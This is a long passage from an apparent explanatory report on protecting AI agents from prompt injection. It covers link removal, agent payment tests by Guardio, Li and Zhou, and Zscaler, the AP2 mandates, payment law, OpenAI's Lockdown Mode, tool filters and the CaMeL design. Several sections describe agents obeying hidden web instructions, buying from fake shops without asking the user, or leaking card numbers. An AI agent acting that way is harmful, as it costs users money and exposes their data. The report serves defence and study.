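A reasonable policy would follow the same division and remove links where they add little, as in diagrams, and from messages that an agent sends on its own initiative. In answers to questions about the web, links are much of what the user wants, so a vendor has to check them for the user's data, check their destinations, and accept that the destination check will sometimes fail.

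### Singapore's banks stop sending links

Singapore has tried removing links on a national scale, though from banks' messages rather than an assistant's answers. In December 2021, scammers sent texts under the name of OCBC, one of the country's largest banks, so phones placed them in the same thread as the bank's genuine messages. Links in the texts led to a copy of OCBC's website, and 790 customers lost a total of S$13.7 million.

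On 19 January 2022 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the banks, and the Association of Banks in Singapore announced that banks would remove clickable links from emails and texts to retail customers. The banks had two weeks to do it. They also had to introduce several other protections:

- By default, a customer would receive a notice of any transfer above S$100, or a lower limit.
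- A new digital token, the software on a phone that approves logins and payments, would not work for at least 12 hours.
- When someone asked to change a customer's phone number or email address, the bank would alert the customer through the old one.
- Banks would consider a waiting period before other important changes to an account.

The ban on links was meant to give customers a simple test, since scammers would still send them. If a bank never sends links, any link that appears to come from the bank is a sign of fraud, and the customer does not have to judge the address.

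It is unclear from the later figures whether the ban reduced phishing. Singapore's police recorded 5,023 phishing scams in 2021 and 7,097 in 2022, the year of the ban. The number fell to 5,938 in 2023 and rose to 8,552 in 2024. Losses to scams of all kinds grew from S$632 million in 2021 to S$1.1 billion in 2024.

Losses among bank customers might have been higher without the ban, so this does not show that it failed. The police also count phishing that impersonates shops, delivery firms and government offices, which the ban never covered. Victims lost most of the money to other kinds of fraud, such as fake jobs and investments, and scammers increasingly reached people through messaging apps and social media.

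There is also no good evidence that the ban on links succeeded. The country's telecoms regulator reported that scams by text message fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, but it credited a new register of sender names, which opened in March 2022 and made it harder to forge a bank's name. The ban on links, the waiting periods and the publicity about OCBC all came in the same few months. Because every bank changed its practice at about the same time, no group of customers still received links and could serve as a comparison.

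The waiting periods and notices may have helped as much as the ban. They affect s in the formula above, because they give a customer who has already clicked and typed in a password time to realize something is wrong. The retired doctor in California kept his money for a similar reason.

An AI vendor could enforce such a ban more firmly than the banks could. The banks controlled only their own messages, so a forged text message could still contain a live link. The software that displays an assistant's answers can disable every link in them, including any planted by an attacker. However, a bank loses little by leaving links out, because it can tell customers to open its app instead, while an assistant that helps people find things on other companies' websites has no such substitute.

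### Phones that disable links from strangers

Apple's messaging app, iMessage, comes closer to what an assistant's software could do. It shows links in texts from unknown senders, but the user can't tap to open them until they reply or add the sender to their contacts. This is sensible because people usually answer senders they know and ignore strangers.

Scammers responded by asking recipients to reply. In January 2025 the news site BleepingComputer reported on texts about unpaid road tolls and undelivered parcels that told recipients to send back a single letter, after which the link would work. Many people are used to such requests because businesses ask them to confirm appointments by replying to a text. The scammer also learns from the reply that the number belongs to someone who responds.

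Apple's measure still requires an extra step from the victim, and some people presumably give up or become suspicious at that point, though there are no public figures on how many. But because a reply is enough to restore the links, the restriction becomes a form of confirmation, and the sender of the message wants the user to confirm.

If an assistant disabled its links but offered a button to restore them, hostile text could lead the model to tell the user that clicking the button is a routine step, and the user would be hearing this from an assistant they already trust. The vendor could instead put the choice in a settings page or leave it to a company's administrator. Hostile text might still persuade the user to change the setting, but they would have to leave the conversation to do it, and the settings page could carry an explanation that the attacker had not written. Disabling links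 also leaves the rest of the answer intact, including any phone number it tells the user to call.

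## Payments and purchases

An agent that can make payments may lose its user's money without the user clicking on anything. Software can limit payments more precisely than most other actions because a fixed rule can check each payment's amount, payee and date. However, a purchase can still be a bad one even if it satisfies every rule.

### The stages of a purchase

A shopping agent chooses a product, fills a basket, supplies credentials (such as a card number) and authorises the payment. The payment then settles, meaning the seller receives the money. Developers can add safeguards at any of these stages.

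| Restriction | What it takes away | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No payment tool | Supplying credentials and everything after it | The user pays for a bad basket |
| Blocked financial sites | Moving money at a bank or broker | The agent pays a dishonest shop by card |
| Spending cap | Authorising more than a set amount | The agent wastes any amount below the cap |
| Fixed merchant | Choosing or paying another seller | The agent buys the wrong thing from the right seller |
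| Single-use credential | Using the card again after one payment | The one payment goes to a criminal |
| Final approval by the user | Authorising a payment alone | The user approves a bad purchase |

The first restriction is the strictest, but it's easy to apply incompletely. An agent that controls a web browser can pay without a special tool by filling in a shop's payment form. If the browser has stored the user's card, the developer has to remove it too.

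Blocking AI agents from financial sites protects the accounts where a mistake could cost the most. It does little against fake bank sites, because a list of real banks will not include a copy created last week.

Restrictions can also apply at settlement, when the money moves. Singapore's banks introduced waiting periods that work at this stage or just before it. Cardholders can dispute a payment afterwards, but cryptocurrency transfers are normally irreversible.

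### Tests in which agents paid

*Scamlexity*, by the security company Guardio, describes an August 2025 test of Comet, a Perplexity browser with a built-in agent. The researchers used an AI tool to build a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. The shop was an ordinary scam of the kind people meet through advertisements and search results, and contained no hidden instructions for the agent.

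In some runs, Comet refused because the shop looked suspicious, and in others it asked the user to complete the checkout. Sometimes it added the watch to the basket, filled in the address and card details stored in the browser, and bought it without asking. Guardio doesn't say how many runs it did, so the test shows that Comet could buy from a fake shop but not how often it would. Guardio also directed Comet to the shop, so it did not test whether Comet would have picked that shop on its own.

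Comet had all the credentials it needed, including a card stored in the browser. Without that card, it would have had to end every run by refusing or by asking the user a question.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested that stage more systematically in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*. They gave a made-up user's address and card number to Anthropic's Computer Use, an early agent that worked through a computer's screen. They then built a website for a nonexistent refrigerator, with a form for card details, and posted about it on Reddit.

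The agent gave up the card details in all 10 trials when it reached the website through a Reddit post, but in none of 10 when the researchers gave it the site's address directly. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to be chance. The results are consistent with a true rate as low as about 69% in the first case and as high as about 31% in the second.

Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the agent trusted the website because a familiar platform had led to it. If they are right, restricting which sites the agent starts from would give little protection, since it started from a reputable one. Restricting who may receive the card number would have worked in all 20 trials. The researchers also warn that MultiOn, a second agent they examined, could keep a card number in its long-term memory after a purchase, leaving the number exposed during unrelated tasks.

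These tests used agents from 2025, and newer models resist hostile text much better. The latest of the three tests, from July 2026, includes several newer models and uses websites that criminals built.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes a website that posed as the documentation for a piece of programming software. The attacker used text hidden from human readers to tell visiting agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The site accepted cards and cryptocurrency, and buyers who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake licence key. Zscaler traced ten GitHub repositories to the same attacker, each of which led to a similar site.

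Zscaler then built its own agent with a browser and a payment tool, and ran it on 26 models. Four of them paid: two of Meta's Llama models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. That is 15% of the models, but the share of attempts or users could differ because people use some models more than others. Zscaler wanted to measure the greatest possible exposure, so it gave the agent no spending limit and no one to ask before paying.

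A spending cap would have done little to stop this $3 payment, because few people would set a cap below that amount. An attacker who takes $3 from each of many agents may still profit. A fixed list of payees would have stopped the payment, provided that the list named the sellers themselves. The fake site took cards through Stripe, which processes payments for many honest businesses, so a rule that allowed any payment through Stripe would have allowed this one.

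Zscaler found a second site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and asked the same 26 models whether it was genuine. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted it as genuine under some conditions. None did when the agent also had the real DeBank site to compare it with. Supplying the right destination in advance therefore helps even when the model makes the decision.

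### Demonstrations are not losses

All three tests used made-up card details, pretend money or a shop that the researchers owned. Only the sites that Zscaler found belonged to criminals, and there is little evidence that those sites took money from anyone's agent. The attacker's cryptocurrency address had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks. The site also showed its payment options to human programmers, so any payments it did receive could have come from a person rather than an agent.

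OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's report does not support that claim, which comes from an AI-generated summary. Zscaler's phrase "measurable real-world impact" refers to the results of its own sandboxed test.

No loss from a payment made by an agent has been documented, but that is only mildly reassuring. Few agents could pay for anything until recently, and a user who loses $3 may never notice. A Ukrainian man reported losing $2.1 million through a link from ChatGPT, but he approved the transaction himself, so his case is weak evidence about agents that pay. A spending cap would still have limited his loss.

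### What the products allow

OpenAI has changed its approach to purchases several times. In July 2025 it released an agent that could shop through a browser, and said it had trained the agent to ask before buying anything and to refuse bank transfers. That September it added Instant Checkout, which let people buy from certain shops within a conversation.

Instant Checkout, OpenAI's feature for buying products in ChatGPT, relied on a restricted credential. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, a technical document for sellers and their payment companies, describes exchanging the user's card for a token, a stand-in number that works once, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. These restrictions limit what a thief could spend with a stolen token. The Keyword's *OpenAI drops plan for direct checkout inside ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI later gave up direct purchases in the chat and sent buyers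 to the shops' own apps and websites instead. The assistant therefore no longer handled the last stages of the purchase, but OpenAI said it made the change to suit shops and users better and did not mention security.

The assistant can now make payments again. In June 2026 Visa began building its payment network into ChatGPT, according to ABC News' *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (2026). On 13 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, developed with Visa, Mastercard and American Express. It is initially available to American Pro subscribers, through personal agents that OpenAI calls dots.

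*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how ChatGPT Wallet handles payments. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves the payment with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network waits for this approval before issuing a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop ever receives the real card details.

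The order of these steps matters because an agent that uses Wallet holds nothing worth stealing until the user has approved a particular purchase. In the tests by Guardio and by Li, Zhou and colleagues, the agent had a working card number from the start, so the user's protection depended on the model's judgement at every page. Hostile text could still get an agent that uses Wallet to request approval for a bad purchase, and although a fingerprint proves who approved it, that person may not have looked closely.

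OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls ChatGPT Wallet the first wallet to combine hidden card details with a security check for every purchase. The check on every purchase may not last. Steele (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the company eventually wants agents to have more control. Constantin adds that users would then set limits on spending, categories or periods of time, which would replace confirming each purchase. Users can also turn on OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which disables shopping and finance features.

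Google and Anthropic also relied on confirmation when they introduced their browser agents. Google announced in December 2025 that the agent in Chrome would ask the user before completing a purchase or payment, and before opening certain sensitive sites, such as banking sites. It could sign in to sites with the user's permission, but the model would not see the saved passwords. When Anthropic began testing its Chrome extension in August 2025, it had Claude ask before making purchases and also blocked it from whole categories of sites, including financial services. Blocking is the firmer measure, but it meant that users could not get Claude's help with a bank statement.

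Some businesses block AI agents themselves, with much the same result for the user as when an AI company blocks a site in its agent's software. Constantin reports that United Airlines will block agents from booking tickets, Amazon stops them from making purchases, and the financial firms Schwab and JPMorgan also block them. Other sites block agents by accident, and fraud checks sometimes cancel a legitimate purchase because an agent made it. OpenAI has published guidance for businesses that want to let its agents through, and is working with several fraud-detection companies on the problem.

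### How a signed mandate binds a payment

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to let any agent pay any shop under limits that both sides can check. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in. AP2 mainly relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. The signature lets anyone detect whether a record was changed after it was signed.

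AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent itself as a potential attacker, because a language model runs it. When the user is present, a purchase by card goes like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of its contents and price.
2. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate, for the shop, covers what the user is buying. The payment mandate, for the companies that handle the money, covers the payee, the amount and the card.
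3. A "trusted surface" shows both to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar check. This is a screen run by ordinary code, and AP2 forbids the use of a language model there.
4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment mandate and releases a token.
5. The shop checks the checkout mandate against the basket and takes the payment.

A hash links these records. A hash function H turns a document into a short string of characters, and in practice nobody can find two documents that produce the same string. Both mandates contain H(b), where b is the basket record that the shop signed. If hostile text causes the agent to swap the basket for another, b′, after the user approves, then H(b′) ≠ H(b) and the shop must refuse the sale.

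The harder case is a purchase in the user's absence, such as an instruction to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. Here the user signs "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished basket. They also name a cryptographic key that belongs to the agent, so that nobody else can use them. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key and presents both sets. If the conditions are c₁ to cₖ and the purchase is x, the payment may go ahead only if

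c₁(x) = c₂(x) = … = cₖ(x) = 1

where each condition equals 1 if the purchase meets it and 0 otherwise. AP2 requires ordinary code to do the checking. (Texts about the first version, including PayPal's introduction for developers, use the names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate" for similar records.)

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists conditions that a user can sign, including permitted payees, a range for the amount, a total budget, a limit on how often the agent may pay, and a range of dates. The checkout mandate can add a list of exact products, each identified by the shop's own code.

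These conditions work like allow-lists, and they cover only what the user or the agent remembered to include. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The software can check the price, but no standard condition expresses "near the main stage", so the model has to judge that part unless somebody defines a new condition for it. However, AP2 lets a shop bring the user back in when a request is not for a specific product.

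The agent drafts the mandate, which is another weak point. If hostile text reaches the agent before the user signs, the draft may name the wrong shop or set too high a spending limit. The trusted surface will show the draft accurately, but the user has to notice the problem. The approval may also carry the signature of the agent's provider instead of the user's. Shops and banks then have to trust that the provider asked the user.

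A mandate could also be used twice. AP2 forbids an agent to present a second purchase under an open mandate unless the first was rejected, but the agent is the one participant that hostile text can deceive. The company that holds the card details should also count the purchases made under each mandate, as it must to enforce a budget. Version 0.2 also leaves some doubt about the unit of a spending limit. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one program writes 12000 to mean $120 and another reads it as dollars, the cap is a hundred times too high.

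### The card networks' schemes

In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced programmes for shopping agents, called Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Both replace the card number with a token, as the networks already did for phone payments. Each token is tied to one agent, so it is of little use to a thief, and the bank can see that software made the purchase. The user can limit what the agent spends. Visa added a way for agents to sign their requests to shops, so that a shop can tell an approved agent from an unknown program.

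A card token shows that an agent may use a particular card within certain limits. AP2 differs mainly in that its pair of mandates also shows which basket, or which conditions, the user agreed to. The card network can enforce these limits at any shop that takes its cards, but a shop has to adopt AP2 before it can check a checkout mandate. AP2 does not depend on cards, and its designers plan to add bank transfers and digital currencies.

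A company can use both approaches, though neither involves evaluating the goods. In AP2's description of a card purchase, the holder of the card details may send the payment mandate to the network and receive a token restricted to that purchase.

### An example with $120

Suppose that Sam, the user in the earlier examples, lets an agent spend up to $120 on shoes at one named shop today. The software permits a purchase only if it is from that shop, costs no more than $120 and is made today. Hostile text, or just a misleading page, could then steer the agent in one of three ways.

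| The agent tries to buy | Merchant | Amount | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes for $110 at another shop | Fails | Passes | Passes | Blocked |
| A $900 item at the named shop | Passes | Fails | Passes | Blocked |
| Badly made shoes for $115 at the named shop | Passes | Passes | Passes | Paid |

The rule blocks the first two purchases, however convincing the text was. It allows the third because it doesn't cover quality. Sam could prevent the third purchase by naming the exact shoe, but then Sam would have done the choosing, leaving the agent little to do. Sam could also ask to approve the final basket, which helps if the poor quality is visible on the screen.

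The third case is more likely if the named shop is a marketplace, because a criminal can list goods there as an outside seller and so appear under a permitted name. AP2's merchant record has fields for an identifier, a name and a website, but none for a seller within a marketplace. Sam would do better to name a shop that sells only its own stock.

The rule limits each purchase but not the total, so it would let an agent make eight purchases of $115 in one day and spend $920. This is why AP2 has a separate budget condition. If s is the amount already spent and a is the price of the new purchase, the condition is s + a ≤ $120, so the second pair of shoes fails.

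Because the total is limited, Sam can work out the worst case in advance. In the earlier example, attackers deceived the agent 3% of the time, and the expected loss was $6,000 a year. If each of the 20 attacks a year could take at most $120 instead of $10,000, the expected loss would fall to 20 × 0.03 × $120 = $72 a year. The cap doesn't interfere with Sam's purchase as long as the shoes cost less than $120.

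### When the law requires the user's approval

European Union law already imposes one of these restrictions. The second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. The bank must check at least two of three things: something the payer knows, such as a password, something the payer has, such as a phone, and something the payer is, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the payer must also see the amount and payee, and the approval becomes invalid if either changes.

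An agent can fill in a European checkout form, but the bank then asks the user to approve the payment on their phone. Lawmakers designed this step to stop card thieves, but it has much the same effect as AP2's closed mandate. AP2 allows for the step and requires the trusted surface to show the bank's request to the user. The protection disappears if the user gives the agent access to the phone's messages or banking app, since the agent could then approve its own payments.

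The rule's exemptions weaken it for agents in particular. Banks may skip the check for online payments of up to €30, until these add up to €100 or there have been five in a row. They may also skip it for payees the user has marked as trusted, for repeated payments of the same amount, and for payments that look low-risk. Zscaler's $3 licence would fall well under the €30 threshold. A cryptocurrency transfer from a user's own wallet involves no bank to apply the rule.

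American law has no general equivalent, so the fingerprint check in ChatGPT Wallet is OpenAI's choice, and OpenAI can drop it.

### Who bears the loss

How well payment law protects a user depends mostly on whether they authorised the payment. If they did not, they are well protected. A European bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and can charge the customer at most €50 unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. For a debit card, the limit is $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days and $500 after that. There may be no limit if the customer ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days.

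Lawmakers wrote these rules before agents could shop, so they don't clearly cover an agent's mistaken payment. Suppose Comet buys a watch from a fake shop without asking the user. The user can argue that they never consented to pay that shop. The bank can answer that the user told the agent to buy a watch and let it use the card. American debit card rules strengthen the bank's answer. Under them, a payment is not unauthorised if the customer gave the card to the person who made it, unless the customer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. It is uncertain whether a court would treat software as a person under this rule.

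If the user approved the payment with a fingerprint, it generally counts as authorised, even if the shop was fake. The user may still recover the money through a chargeback, in which the card issuer takes a disputed payment back from the seller, for example because the goods never arrived. OpenAI has kept this protection in Wallet for eligible disputes. A victim who paid by bank transfer usually has fewer ways to recover the money. The UK is an exception. Since October 2024, payment firms there have had to reimburse most people whom a fraudster tricks into making a transfer, up to £85,000. That rule was written for cases in which the fraudster deceived the customer, so it is unclear whether it would apply if only the agent was deceived.

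Signed mandates would settle some disputes over payments made by agents. If an agent paid $900 under a $120 mandate, the record would prove that the user never agreed to the payment and that somebody failed to check it against the limit. If the user had signed a mandate to pay a fake shop, the record would count against them. AP2 provides this evidence but leaves others to set the rules for disputes, including who pays when only the agent was at fault.

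AI companies have so far kept themselves out of the chain of responsibility for agents' purchases. Under OpenAI's specification for delegated payments, OpenAI is not the seller, and the shop and its payment company handle refunds and chargebacks. Shops therefore carry much of the risk of an agent's mistakes, which gives them a reason to turn agents away. Developers are best placed to restrict their agents, but they have less reason to do so because they don't have to cover these losses.

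The rules on unauthorised payments don't help Sam with the badly made $115 shoes, because the purchase was within the limits Sam set. A chargeback would probably fail too if the shoes match their description. In the EU, Sam could return them within 14 days under the right to withdraw from most online purchases, if the seller is a business. Elsewhere, a return would depend on the shop's policy.

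## Limiting the whole set of tools an agent holds

A restriction on images, web addresses, links or payments blocks one route of attack, but an attacker can try another. Tenable's researchers, for example, turned to Gemini's browsing tool when its images were blocked. A developer can prevent some of these workarounds by limiting which tools the agent has. Security engineers call this least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its work requires.

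Developers limit an agent's whole set of tools in two ways. In a fixed mode, the user turns on a setting that always removes the same functions, whatever the user asks for. With per-task limits, software picks a new set of tools for each request, so an agent that is summarising mail cannot send any. A fixed mode is easier to make secure, because nothing in the conversation affects what it removes. Per-task limits take fewer functions away from the user, but a person or a model has to choose the tools every time, and an attacker may try to influence the choice.

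### What OpenAI's Lockdown Mode switches off

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the company released Lockdown Mode on 13 February for organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On 4 June it began extending the mode to personal accounts and self-managed business accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that this includes free accounts. OpenAI designed the mode for a small number of people, such as executives and security teams, and says most users do not need it.

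Lockdown Mode does not keep hostile text away from the model. It removes routes by which data could leave afterwards. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, describes these changes:

| Function | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, so search results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
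| Deep Research | Off |
| Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off |
| Canvas | Users cannot let the programs it writes connect to the network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse, but can still use files the user uploads |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | OpenAI blocks live access and any changes to outside services that conflict with the mode's protections; the finance and shopping features are unavailable |

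Browsing in Lockdown Mode sends no live requests beyond OpenAI's network, which makes this limit stricter than the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to web addresses. However, the user loses access to current information, such as today's train times.

Lockdown Mode does not change memory, file uploads, the sharing of conversations or the use of conversations to train models. It also does not affect Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose network access developers control through a separate setting. Someone who turns on Lockdown Mode and then connects Codex to their email could easily overlook this. Codex leaked emails through an image in April.

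Apple has offered a setting with the same name on iPhones since 2022, for people who may be targets of spyware. It blocks most kinds of message attachment and turns off link previews, among other things, so its users also give up some features for more protection.

### Connected apps, and who can see what they do

In organisations with managed accounts, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable connected apps, because some work depends on them. An administrator decides which apps, and which actions within them, remain available. OpenAI ranks the choices by risk:

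| Risk | Actions |
|---|---|
| High, not recommended | Anything in an untrusted app, including reading; changes made through a trusted app if outsiders might see the result |
| Medium, use with caution | Reading through a trusted app; searching an index that the administrator maintains; changes made through a trusted app if only trusted people can see the result |

The ranking has no low-risk category. Even an action that only reads can supply private material for an attacker to steal through another route.

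When a tool lets an agent make changes, the administrator has to check who can see the result. A few colleagues can see a note added to a private document, but anyone can see a comment on a public project. Checking this is better than relying on an app's reputation, which did not keep the lists of permitted domains safe at Superhuman and Microsoft. It also takes a lot of work, because one app may offer dozens of actions and the answer can change when someone alters a folder's sharing settings.

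Lockdown Mode removes a fixed set of features from a personal account, but in a large organisation the administrator chooses how strict it is. If one of an employee's roles permits an action and a Lockdown Mode role forbids it, OpenAI applies the restriction.

### Where Lockdown Mode can still fail

On a personal account, the user can turn the mode off for one chat from a label beside the text box. Without this option, someone who needed a single live search might turn the mode off everywhere and forget to turn it back on. But an attacker can also try to get the user to turn the mode off for a chat. A stored web page can still contain hostile instructions, which might lead the model to tell the user that the answer requires live browsing.

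OpenAI says Lockdown Mode substantially reduces the risk of data theft but does not guarantee that theft cannot happen. It says risk remains from apps that are still enabled, combinations of functions that nobody foresaw, and new techniques. It adds that instructions hidden in an uploaded file could still make an answer wrong.

In November, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that data could leave ChatGPT even with Lockdown Mode on. ChatGPT can show a preview of a web page whose code appears in an answer. Researchers at the security company Check Point found that the preview was restricted but windows opened from it were not. Data could leave through those windows, which could also have shown the user a phishing page. OpenAI has fixed the flaw. Earlier in the year, Check Point had found a different leak in ChatGPT, which OpenAI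 fixed on 20 February, a week after Lockdown Mode first appeared. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the earlier leak.

Lockdown Mode starts with all of ChatGPT's features and restricts some of them. Any feature that OpenAI adds or overlooks can therefore give attackers a new route until the mode restricts it too. An agent that starts with no tools avoids most of this weakness.

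Willison (2026) approves of the mode because its limits are deterministic and do not depend on an AI system that an attacker could deceive. But he also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a determined attacker, which seems right. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, defends the division by saying that the loss of function is worthwhile for people at elevated risk. In the inequality n × p × L > V, such people have a higher n (more attacks) and a higher L (more loss from each successful attack), but about the same V (the value of the missing functions) as anyone else.

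### A filter that picks tools before the agent reads

The *AgentDojo* benchmark (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) included a simple per-task limit on the agent's tools. It simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software with 70 tools, and combined 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases.

A tool filter shows the model the user's request and the list of available tools, and the model selects the ones the task needs. The software then disables the others before the agent starts to read emails, web pages or files. The model may choose badly, but the attacker's text has not reached it when it makes the choice.

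With GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, attackers succeeded in 47.7% of cases without a defence and 7.5% when a filter limited the agent's tools. This filter also slightly raised the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed while under attack, from 50.0% to 56.3%. A content filter that examined what the tools returned, and stopped the agent if it detected an injection, lowered that share to 21.1% because it raised so many false alarms.

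In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) scored the same filter again on 76 of the tasks and found an attack success rate of 6.5%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 69.7% of tasks with the filter and 67.1% without it, so the filter did not measurably reduce task completion.

An agent can lose most of its tools and work just as well because many of the benchmark's users only ask it to read information, which doesn't require the sending tools that attackers want it to use. In one case that Shavit describes, the user asks who else is invited to a networking event, and the event's description contains an instruction to email the attacker. The undefended agent obeyed it. Answering the question takes only calendar and contact lookups, so limiting the agent to the tools the question requires blocks the email without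 affecting the answer.

### Summarising an inbox and replying to it

Suppose Sam asks an agent to summarise today's mail, and one message contains instructions for the agent to forward Sam's invoices to a stranger. Later, Sam asks the agent to answer every supplier who has requested a copy of an invoice, and the same message is still in the inbox.

| | Summarise today's mail | Answer requests for invoices |
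|---|---|---|
| Tools that Sam's task needs | Read mail | Read mail, open invoices, send mail |
| Tools that the attack needs | Open invoices, send mail | Open invoices, send mail |
| Result of allowing only what the task needs | The attack fails and Sam loses nothing | The agent can still carry out the attack |

The user's task is possible only if the software permits every tool that the task needs. Limiting the tools is certain to stop an attack only if the attack needs at least one tool that the software doesn't permit. When the task needs every tool that the attack needs, as in the invoice task, no limit can both allow the task and be certain to stop the attack.

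Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of their cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. If those cases were as easy to attack as the rest, a perfect choice of tools would still leave an attack success rate of about 0.17 × 47.7%, or 8.1%. The measured rate was already 7.5%, so choosing whole tools better would probably help very little.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) reaches a similar result with a harsher test. Its software inserted the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had been completely taken over, and checked whether permissions would stop it. In 14 of the 18 remaining failures (78%), the attack used the same type of action as the user's task.

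To protect the invoice task, the software has to limit what the agent does with each tool. It might let the agent send mail only to addresses in Sam's supplier list, and attach only files from the invoice folder. The stranger would then receive nothing, but neither would a supplier who writes from a new address, until Sam updates the list.

Shavit measured the overhead of such finer limits. A model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes a plan that specifies the permitted tools, any inputs the request determines, and sometimes the order of the steps. Ordinary code checks each call against the plan in a few microseconds.

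| Limits | Attack success rate | Legitimate tasks with at least one flagged call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 0% |
| Tools and inputs, with local reading exempt | 4.3% | 27.6% |
| Tools, inputs and order, with no exemption | 3.3% | 40% |

Shavit also gives a lower figure for the middle row, with 8.8% of legitimate tasks blocked. That figure leaves out calls that the software only flagged, whereas the attack success rate counts a flagged attack as stopped, so 27.6% is the fairer comparison. Compared with the plain tool filter, the finer limits seem to stop a few more attacks but interrupt more than a quarter of legitimate tasks. Limits on the order of steps caused the most interruptions.

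The exemption for local reading is more promising. Shavit sorted the benchmark's 69 distinct tools into 44 that only read the user's own data, 24 that change or send something, and one that fetches web pages. Letting the agent use the 44 reading tools freely did not help attackers at the step where harm occurs, but exempting the web page tool did help them. A developer can therefore leave most reading tools available and concentrate restrictions on the outlets, at least when the agent's answer is not itself an outlet.

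These results come from replaying recorded runs of GPT-4o, assuming that an agent will not find another way to do the same thing when a tool call is blocked. When Shavit ran a small live test with a current agent, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so the test could not show whether the limits helped.

### Keeping hostile text away from the plan

A tool filter also fails when nobody can list the tools in advance. If Sam asks an agent to find out why a delivery is late, which tools it needs next depends on what is in the first email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) offers more flexible ways to build an agent. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six patterns, which developers can combine.

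| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a few prepared actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, because the model does not read them |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
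| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools examines each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly classified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text; another reads it but has no tools | Alter the text that the reading model produces |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Alter the data that the program handles |
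| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Nothing in the final answer if it was in the deleted message, but it can still affect the query |

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, depends on placeholders. If a user asks the agent to email a meeting's organiser, the reading model finds the address and the software stores it under a name such as VAR1. The planning model can issue a command to email VAR1 without seeing its contents, so it cannot follow hostile instructions stored there.

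CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and other researchers published in 2025, takes this separation further and is the main example of the code-then-execute pattern. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain the pattern with a user who wants to send today's schedule to a boss named John Doe:

1. The planning model reads only the request. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, has another model format the result, and emails it to John Doe.
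2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. If a calendar entry contains hostile text, the model that formats the schedule may obey it, but that model has no tools.
4. The program has already fixed the recipient and the number of emails, so the attacker can change only what John Doe reads.

CaMeL also labels data as the program runs, recording where each piece came from and who may receive it. The interpreter checks these labels, called capabilities, before it lets a tool act. This check matters when a task takes the recipient's address from an untrusted email.

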